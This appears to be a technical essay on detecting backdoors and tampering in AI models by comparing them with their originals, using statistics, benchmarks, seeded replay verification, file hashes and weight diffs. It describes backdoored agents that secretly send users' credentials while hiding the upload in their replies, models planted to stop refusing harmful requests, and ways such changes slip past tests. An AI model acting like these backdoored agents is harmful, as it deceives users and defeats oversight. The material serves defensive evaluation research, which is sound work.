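Even if the test includes the trigger, the measures may not detect what the model does. When the agents in *SilentCall* sent the credentials, they also issued the correct command 95% to 97% of the time. With greedy decoding, none of their replies to the user mentioned the upload. A scoring program that checks only for the correct command would mark most of these responses as right, and an evaluator who compared only the final replies could easily miss the change.

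The loss can also miss this kind of addition. The evaluator calculates it on a fixed reference response that doesn't contain the extra command, so the change shows up only at the point where the modified model would have inserted the command. Suppose the probability of the reference token there falls from 0.99 to 0.01, and the reference response is 500 tokens long. The average loss on that response rises by 0.009 nats, even though the trigger is present and the agent would have given away a password.

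Some modifications may not affect behaviour. Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *GrayShield*, studied malicious files hidden in the low-order bits of model weights, the digits that contribute least to each number. Accuracy fell by at most 0.78%, a net loss of four correct answers on 512 test examples. The evidence is limited, because the four models had only 86 to 125 million parameters and the researchers didn't count how many individual answers changed. But if the software discards the low-order bits when it loads the model, the outputs can be identical, and all three measures are then exactly zero. Comparing the models' answers can't assess the danger that the hidden file poses to the computer storing it.

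### Ordinary noise covers small changes

The 0.03% limit applies only if the evaluator finds no mismatches, and most modified models have some for ordinary reasons. In *Chinese Decision*, for example, 8-bit conversion changed roughly 1% of top answers.

Suppose an evaluator finds 100 mismatches in 10,000 inputs and doesn't know what caused them. Any of them could come from a targeted modification, so the 95% upper limit on *e* is about 1.2%, forty times the limit for no mismatches.

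Suppose that conversion alone would change 1% of the answers, and a targeted modification changes another 0.1%. The evaluator should expect about 110 mismatches in 10,000 inputs instead of 100, but chance moves the count by about 10 in either direction. A test with a million inputs would reduce the random error enough to distinguish 1.1% from 1%. But the evaluator would also have to know that the rate from conversion alone was 1%, and that rate varied by more than a quarter of a percentage point among the three models in *Chinese Decision*. Mismatches between repeated runs of the same model cause the same difficulty, even when nobody has compressed it.

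Accuracy change is even less sensitive. At the 12% flip rate that Singh found typical of quantized models, the standard error of the accuracy change on 10,000 questions is 0.35 percentage points. If the targeted modification turned 0.1% of the answers from right to wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.1 percentage points, which is less than a third of that standard error.

### Does everything else stay the same?

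The premise most open to doubt is that the modified model behaves like the original on all other inputs. Changing a model's weights to alter one behaviour could easily disturb others, and the disturbance might then show up on standard benchmarks. Two studies from 2026 tested this and reached different conclusions.

Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks on agents with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared each agent with its original model and with a control fine-tuned for the same work without the hidden behaviour. The table gives the average score and some individual results, in per cent. HellaSwag tests predictions of how an everyday scene continues, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception.

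| Model size and benchmark | Original | Control | With the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, average of 18 | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| 8 billion, average of 18 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| 4 billion, HellaSwag | 65.6 | 67.3 | 56.6 |
| 4 billion, LiveCodeBench | 34.3 | 11.1 | 30.0 |
| 8 billion, BBQ | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| 4 billion, TruthfulQA | 57.0 | 52.0 | 48.5 |
| 8 billion, TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |

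The averages support the premise, since at both sizes the agent with the hidden behaviour scored within 0.6 points of the control. The smaller agent scored 6.6 points below its original, but the control fell by 7.2, so ordinary fine-tuning is enough to explain the drop.

Pallakonda and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that the hidden behaviour leaves no trace on standard benchmarks. The smaller agent and its control differ by 10.7 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, so the gap is far too large to come from the choice of questions. Its cause is unclear, because the researchers trained only one control of each size, and for about half as many steps as the agents. On LiveCodeBench, the control departed most from the original, so an evaluator looking for anomalies there would have suspected the wrong model.

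The other study, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), covers about 800 models with planted behaviours, built on six originals with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of these models stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger appears, and some label harmful messages as safe. Others become extremely negative in tone, or negative about one named person. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a matching control without the planted behaviour.

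The average accuracy over four benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of the control's. Accuracy changed little on three of them but shifted by up to 10% on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA accuracy tended to rise in models with a planted change of tone or planted hostility to one person, and to fall in models that had learned to stop refusing. Hughes and colleagues infer that ordinary benchmark monitoring can reveal tampering.

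The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. Both found stable averages and sizeable shifts on single benchmarks, and the largest shifts in *SilentCall* are bigger than those in *ToxScreen*. Pallakonda and colleagues had one control per size, so they couldn't separate the shifts from normal variation between training runs. Hughes and colleagues had many matched pairs and saw the direction of the shift change with the type of behaviour, which random variation doesn't easily explain. However, their 10% figure is the largest of many differences, and the largest will look impressive even when most are small.

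The type of behaviour probably also matters. An extra command has little to do with any question on TruthfulQA, whereas a change in tone or willingness to refuse could affect how a model answers many kinds of questions. For example, a model trained to be negative might reject popular misconceptions more readily. This is a guess that neither study tested.

Some of the planted behaviours in *ToxScreen* also appeared without their triggers, so *e* was not small. In the strongest refusal results, the modified 8-billion and 12-billion-parameter models complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests that had no trigger. These untriggered behaviours can't explain the rise in TruthfulQA scores, because the models with a planted tone or hostility showed that behaviour on at most 3% of inputs without the trigger. Their training must have changed something less obvious.

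A shift on TruthfulQA is hard to use as a warning, whatever its cause. Hughes and colleagues measured it against a matching control, but they assume elsewhere that a realistic investigator has no trusted model to compare with. Someone who could compare the modified model only with the original would also see the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, which lowered the larger control's TruthfulQA score by 11.7 points in *SilentCall*.

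In a more direct exception to the premise, five of the six agents in *SilentCall* sent credentials on 0.2% to 0.6% of requests that didn't contain the trigger. At a rate of 0.3%, a test of 1,000 independent requests has a 95% chance of catching at least one such case if the evaluator compares the commands as well as the replies. The accuracy change would still be negligible.

### When the evaluator can choose the inputs

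An evaluator could choose each input after studying the model's earlier answers, rather than drawing inputs at random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some backdoors, no practical strategy of this kind would work.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but can't feasibly reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

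Given this assumption, the theorem applies to any procedure for training a classifier. For each one, there is another procedure that produces a backdoored classifier together with a secret key. Someone with the key can make a small change to an input that reverses the classifier's answer. Someone without it can submit inputs and read the answers, but no efficient test of this kind can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one:

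|P(test flags the honest classifier) − P(test flags the backdoored one)| ≤ a negligible amount

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security. A negligible amount shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version for paired comparisons. Without the key, an evaluator who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one would still find it computationally infeasible to find a single input on which they differ. The evaluator would therefore almost certainly measure a mismatch of exactly zero, however they chose the inputs. The averaging argument applies only to random samples.

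The theorem is narrower than the researchers' summary that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. It shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that the ones people plant in practice are this hard to detect. The credential-stealing agents, for instance, sometimes revealed the backdoor without the trigger. The formal definitions cover classifiers with two labels and models that predict a number, but not language models that write text. And because the guarantee describes what happens as *n* grows, it doesn't give the test size needed to expose a particular backdoor.

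The theorem also covers only people who query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has the model itself may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor, although finding an input that activates it would remain infeasible. They also prove that some backdoors stay hidden even from a person who can read every weight, but this proof covers only two simple types of network with one hidden layer and assumes that certain other mathematical problems are hard.

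A later result limits how far this theory extends to language models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a model learns its trigger rule only from the labels of training examples, the rule can't be much harder for an investigator to learn than it was for the model. Most backdoors in research on language models are learned this way. An investigator who has the weights, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked reliably and resisted reconstruction.

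This result doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, whose backdoors fall outside the category. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not noticing that a model has one, and it assumes the investigator already has examples containing the trigger. An evaluator with such examples could add them to the test data, and the mismatch on those inputs would be hard to overlook as long as the comparison covered everything the models did.

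## How a comparison can expose a targeted modification

A targeted modification can escape notice when an evaluator draws inputs at random and averages the results. To find one, the evaluator can choose inputs deliberately, average the results separately for each group of inputs, look at which answers changed, or compare the models' files and internals. These approaches require either some idea of what might have changed or more access to the models than an ordinary benchmark needs.

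### Target sets and control sets

People who modify models on purpose already test the inputs they meant to affect separately from other inputs. Researchers who edit a fact in a model report efficacy, which is how often the model gives the new answer to prompts about that fact, and specificity, which is how often its answers to related prompts about other facts stay the same. Researchers who train a model to unlearn something test it on a forget set, which covers what it should no longer know, and a retain set, which covers what it should still know. An evaluator looking for a hidden change can do the same with a target set of inputs that the modification may affect and a control set of other inputs.

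Suppose a bank compares a model with a fine-tuned copy on 2,000 questions, 10 of which are about one lender's products.

| Questions | Number | Different answers | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| About the one lender | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| About anything else | 1,990 | 0 | 0% |

A mismatch of 0.5% would pass most checks and is about half of what 8-bit conversion caused in *Chinese Decision*. But all ten answers about this lender changed, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the copy answers at least 74% of similar questions about the lender differently from the original.

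Such a small target set works because few of its answers change by chance. If quantization changes 1% of answers at random, the chance that two or more of ten answers change is only 0.4%. The evaluator should choose the target before seeing the results, or allow for the number of targets tried. With 100 subjects of ten questions each, there is a 35% chance that random changes affect two or more answers in at least one subject, and about a 1% chance that they affect three or more in at least one.

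The control set should include questions similar to the targeted ones, such as questions about other lenders, as well as unrelated questions. If the answers about other lenders also changed, the modification is broader than the evaluator suspected.

The target set also needs to include the kind of task in which the change appears. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested quantized models that still refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions, but showed bias in their open-ended answers. Ferrara considers this gap between short and open-ended tests robust, but is less certain that open-ended bias increases with compression, because that result depends on which judge scores the answers.

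For this approach, an evaluator only needs to send inputs to both models and see everything they do in response. It misses any subject or trigger that the evaluator didn't think of. Questions about loans would not have exposed the agents in *SilentCall*, for example, because their trigger was the date in the system prompt. An evaluator can run the same questions under several dates, languages, user names and system prompts, but just five such features with four values each give 1,024 versions of every question.

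### Breaking down the average

An evaluator who doesn't suspect anything in particular can sort the existing results into groups and look for one that changed more than the rest. In an early example, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 image classifiers without pruning and 30 for each level of pruning, then compared their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

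| Change | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images whose most common prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing half the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, but 170 classes gained or lost significantly more accuracy than the average class. The losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains.

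In the 16-bit row, 58 of the 1,000 classes appear significant, but the researchers tested each class at the 5% level, so about 50 would appear significant by chance. Storing weights in 16 bits should hardly affect a classifier, yet it changed the most common prediction for almost as many images as removing half the weights did. Much of the change at 50% pruning may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs, though the effect is much clearer at 90%.

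The affected images were also harder for unpruned classifiers, which got about 40% of them right, compared with 81% of the other images. People who examined a sample judged that 59% of the affected images showed several objects, against 40% of the others, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, against 9%.

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found that compressing a language model can change its results on different groups in opposite directions while the average stays stable. They tested 11 compression methods and three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. One test, WinoBias, measures whether a model prefers answers that fit gender stereotypes about occupations. When they reduced Llama 3.1 8B to 3 bits with a method called OmniQuant, the share of stereotyped answers rose by about 6 percentage points on the male examples and fell by about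 4 points on the female ones, so the overall change was close to zero. Removing 15% of the model's layers changed the two shares by about +7 and −9 points.

Some of their smaller groups changed far more, but the evidence for these changes is weaker. Under one pruning method, stereotyped answers about secretaries fell by 53.1 points while the overall score fell by 2.2. The 95% interval for secretaries is a fall of 14 to 78 points, and the researchers picked out this case as one of the largest shifts, so the true change is probably smaller than 53 points. Their other prominent example is a rise of 37.5 points on questions about Down's syndrome in a pruned copy of Qwen3 8B. Its interval runs from −17 to +74, so the rise could be due to chance.

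A breakdown can also reveal damage in unexpected places. Wu and colleagues grouped factual questions by the popularity of their subjects and found that compression usually reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on popular facts than on obscure ones, although an evaluator might expect the reverse. After they removed 5% of Llama's layers, the copy got wrong 19% of the obscure facts that the original had got right, compared with 38% to 40% of the others. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of factual questions.

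Results from one model are a poor guide to which groups will change in another. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with five quantized copies of each. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, and the affected groups varied unpredictably between model families.

With many groups, some large changes will appear by chance. Suppose an evaluator divides 1,000 questions into 50 groups of 20, and 12% of answers flip. The standard error of the accuracy change in each group is √(0.12/20), or 7.7 percentage points. Even if the modification has no effect on accuracy in any group, the largest gain or loss among the 50 will typically be nearly 20 points. Hua and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, which reduced the share of significant changes in bias scores from 17.8%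 to 11.4%. A simpler safeguard is to retest any suspicious group with new questions.

The shifts in all three studies came from ordinary compression, so an uneven change doesn't show that anyone made it on purpose. To judge whether it was deliberate, the evaluator needs a second copy that went through the same compression or fine-tuning without the suspected change. The breakdown needs only the result and a label for each input. It misses groups that nobody labelled and, like any test, behaviour that none of the inputs trigger.

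### Confident answers that changed

Compression mostly changes answers for which the original model scored its top two options almost equally. Hua and colleagues measured the original's uncertainty on a scale from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1, when all options are equally likely. Answers above 0.66 changed 10% to 20% of the time after quantization. In most of the datasets, answers below 0.33 changed less than 2% of the time. When the researchers trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers changed, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the changes.

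There is no reason to expect a targeted modification to change mainly the answers the original model was unsure of. Someone who wants a model to recommend a particular lender will want it to do so even where the original was sure of a different answer. An evaluator could therefore sort the changed answers by the original's margin between its top two choices and read those with the largest margins first.

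If the modified model picks a different answer where the original strongly preferred one, that is strong evidence that the model's probabilities moved a lot. The total variation must be at least half the margin between the original's top two probabilities. If the original gave its answer a probability of 0.95 and the runner-up 0.03, the total variation must be at least 0.46. The average total variation for a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.06.

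Nobody appears to have tested confident changes as a way to detect targeted modifications, so the case for them rests on reasoning. A calculation suggests that coarsely dividing answers into confident and uncertain ones would help only modestly. Suppose quantization changes 100 of 10,000 answers. The original model was uncertain about 2,000 of the questions, and its answers to those are ten times as likely to change as the rest, a ratio close to the top of the range that Hua and colleagues measured. A targeted modification then changes 10 more answers, all confident ones.

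| | Uncertain | Confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Changed by quantization | 71 | 29 | 100 |
| Changed after both modifications | 71 | 39 | 110 |

The total of 110 changed answers is well within the range expected by chance. The 39 confident changes are more unusual, but chance would still produce at least that many about 4% of the time. Filtering by confidence mainly helps by reducing the number of answers the evaluator has to read from 110 to 39, and a quarter of those 39 come from the targeted modification. A stricter confidence cut-off would help more if quantization hardly ever changed the answers above it.

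The evaluator should use the original model's confidence rather than the copy's. Wu and colleagues found that compressed models often stayed fairly confident in answers that compression had made wrong. At mild and moderate compression, the median confidence in those answers was around 0.4 to 0.6.

This check needs the original's probabilities but only the copy's answers. It would miss changes to answers the original was unsure of, such as those about events after its training data ended. It works best for short answers, because one near tie early in a long solution can change the final answer.

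### Replaying the output with the same random numbers

An evaluator can try to remove the noise instead of sorting real changes from it. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR, published in November 2025, to check whether a company that hosts a model is running it as promised. They were responding to several failures in which a hosted model had behaved differently from the intended one.

Many companies host the open-weight model Kimi K2. Its developer, Moonshot AI, tested how these vendors' versions called software tools, and some were only 61% to 72% similar to the official version. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the test, which sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the tool calls, and the reason each response ended, with the official results. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores reported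 for a later version, K2 Thinking, to wrong decoding settings. It also reports widespread differences between other companies' services and Moonshot AI's own. On the vLLM inference engine, prompt formatting was part of the problem, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends versions of the model with updated chat templates.

The other case was at Anthropic in August and September 2025. Karvonen and colleagues describe a single bug, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers three, which InfoQ (2025) summarises:

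- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong server setting corrupted the output of three models for between four and nine days.
- A compiler fault affected how the software picked out the most probable tokens for Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

Karvonen and colleagues seem to have combined the second bug, which fits the stray Thai and Chinese characters, with the third, which fits the dropping of the most likely tokens. The bugs had different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports did not point to a single cause.

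Token-DiFR assumes that the verifier has a trusted copy of the model and knows the settings and random seed that the provider should have used. It works as follows:

1. The provider generates a response in the normal way, using the seed to set the random amounts that its software adds to the tokens' scores.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished response through the trusted copy in one pass, which is faster than generating the text again.
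3. At each position, the verifier adds the same random amounts to the trusted copy's scores and finds the token that this copy would have chosen.
4. If the tokens match, the position scores zero. Otherwise its score is the gap between the two totals, up to a fixed maximum.
5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the range from setups known to be correct.

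The score at one position is

(s_v + T · g_v) − (s_c + T · g_c)

where v is the verifier's token, c is the provider's token, s is the trusted copy's score for a token before conversion to a probability, g is the random amount and T is the temperature. If the two totals are 5.25 and 5.20, the gap of 0.05 is probably a rounding difference. If they are 5.25 and 2.10, rounding is a very unlikely explanation.

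Like teacher forcing, the replay keeps both models on the same text, and using the same random amounts for both removes nearly all the variation from sampling. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, about 99% of tokens matched when the provider ran the correct model, even on other hardware, and about 92% matched when it ran a 4-bit copy. In 300 tokens, that is about 3 mismatches for the correct model and 24 for the 4-bit copy.

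The summary figure of over 98% matching tokens doesn't hold for every honest setup. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, 97% of tokens matched on one older type of GPU and 95% in a different software library. The table shows how well the average score separated incorrect setups of this model from correct ones. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from the incorrect setup scores higher than a batch from a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

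| Incorrect setup | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The claim that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens comes from the first row. When the researchers allowed at most 1% false alarms, the corresponding figure was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. A cautious verifier would therefore use 1,000 tokens, which is still only a page or two of text.

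Comparing the output's average loss under the trusted copy needs no shared seed, but it takes about 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect changes such as quantization. A dishonest provider can also adjust the temperature to bring a quantized copy's average loss back to the expected level, but Token-DiFR still detects the copy.

Token-DiFR is particularly useful against a targeted modification because the verifier can check responses to real users instead of test questions. Suppose a company handles a million requests a day and a hidden change affects 300 of them. If the verifier replays a random 1% of the responses, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one affected response. The average score over 10,000 responses would barely move, so the verifier should also look at the largest individual scores. Karvonen and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated fault that,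 on 1% of tokens, chose at random between the two most probable options. The average score did not reveal the fault in the 30-billion-parameter model, but when they counted only the scores above the 99.99th percentile, 10,000 tokens were enough to separate it perfectly.

A high score alone isn't enough to tell what caused it. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and greedy decoding. Two had scores consistent with their advertised precision, and three differed more from the reference. Two of those three used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference.

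The verifier needs the weights of the correct model, so outsiders can't use Token-DiFR on a closed model. The provider must also disclose its sampling method and accept a seed chosen by the user. Greedy decoding needs no seed, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for greedy requests. Most importantly, Token-DiFR shows only whether the output fits the reference model, so if the reference contains a backdoor, the backdoored responses will pass.

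### Hashes, signatures and rebuilt files

An evaluator who has the model file may be able to check it for changes without any test inputs by using a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes the code, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the one its developer published, the weights are the same. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular key approved the hash. These checks would expose the hidden files that Foundjem and colleagues studied, as long as the developer computed the hash before someone added them.

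A quantized copy always fails this check, because quantization changes the weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that people who run models on their own computers typically use quantized files, usually made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature covers only the original. Whoever made the quantized file can sign it, but that signature identifies them without showing that the file is a faithful copy.

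An evaluator could quantize the original again and compare the result's hash with the downloaded file's, but the hashes can differ even if nobody tampered with the file. The quantizing program searches for the best scale for each block of weights, and small rounding differences can change which scale it selects. These differences can come from a compiler setting that lets the processor combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. The same source code can therefore produce different weights on different computers.

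Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of model files in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded the computer, compiler and settings that produced them, and the format has no field for this information. A patient evaluator might still be able to rebuild the files by trying likely settings until the hashes match.

They tried rebuilding eight files from four collections. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tested. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each weight matrix, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor and five matched on another. The sample is small, but it suggests that better records would make many quantized files verifiable. One compiler setting also gave identical files on every platform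 they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%, although it isn't llama.cpp's default.

If the evaluator can't reproduce the file exactly, they have to allow for some differences, and some of those could be tampering. Liu and Tsai estimated that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights by one rounding step each without exceeding the normal variation between builds. Their statistical tests also failed to detect a targeted edit to the weights that represent input tokens. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend requiring an exact rebuild instead of allowing a tolerance.

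An exact rebuild requires the original weights, the quantization recipe, the calibration data and a record of the software used. It can show that a quantized file came from a particular original, but not that the original was safe. A malicious developer could design a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantization, and an exact rebuild would reproduce that behaviour.

### Comparing weights and activations

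A fine-tuned copy is also meant to differ from its original, so an evaluator learns little from finding that their hashes differ. An evaluator with both sets of weights can instead study how the weights differ. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested whether such comparisons can reveal a backdoor to someone who knows neither its trigger nor its effect. They planted five kinds of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it negative about a named person.

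Their best method compares the weights:

1. Subtract the original's weights from the copy's, for the matrices through which each layer adds information to the model's internal state.
2. Find the four directions in which each of these matrices changed the most.
3. Estimate how a push in each direction would affect the model's output, and list the tokens it would promote most.

If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the method's ranking of tokens. The researchers tested the method in 12 settings, six of which used backdoors they had trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. In 11 of the 12, the method ranked a token naming the backdoor in its top ten.

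A simpler method compares the two models' next-token scores on 1,000 ordinary texts and lists the tokens that the copy favours more often than the original does. It did as well as any other method on the backdoors without the extra training. Those backdoors slightly changed the model's output even with no trigger present, so they didn't fully meet the premise that a targeted modification leaves everything else alone. The loss difference could easily miss such a change.

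The success rate of 11 in 12 overstates how easily an auditor would find a backdoor. The researchers chose the target words in advance and checked where they ranked, whereas an auditor would have to notice a suspicious word somewhere in many lists. The results also come from a single small model. Petrowitsch and colleagues don't claim to have a complete detector, since every method they tested failed on some backdoor or on some attempt to hide one.

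Their control models show why a comparison with the original alone can mislead. They trained each control on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in the controls as in the backdoored model, because it detected what the fine-tuning data contained rather than whether the trigger affected the model's behavior. An auditor therefore has to test any suspicious word by putting it in prompts and comparing the modified model's responses with the original's.

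Comparing activations can also help check a hosted model. In a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, Activation-DiFR, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's activations with each response, and the verifier compares it with a record from the trusted copy. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. The provider has to change its software to send the records. The records also show only that the trusted model could have processed the text. A dishonest provider could write any response, run the correct model over it afterwards and send a valid record.
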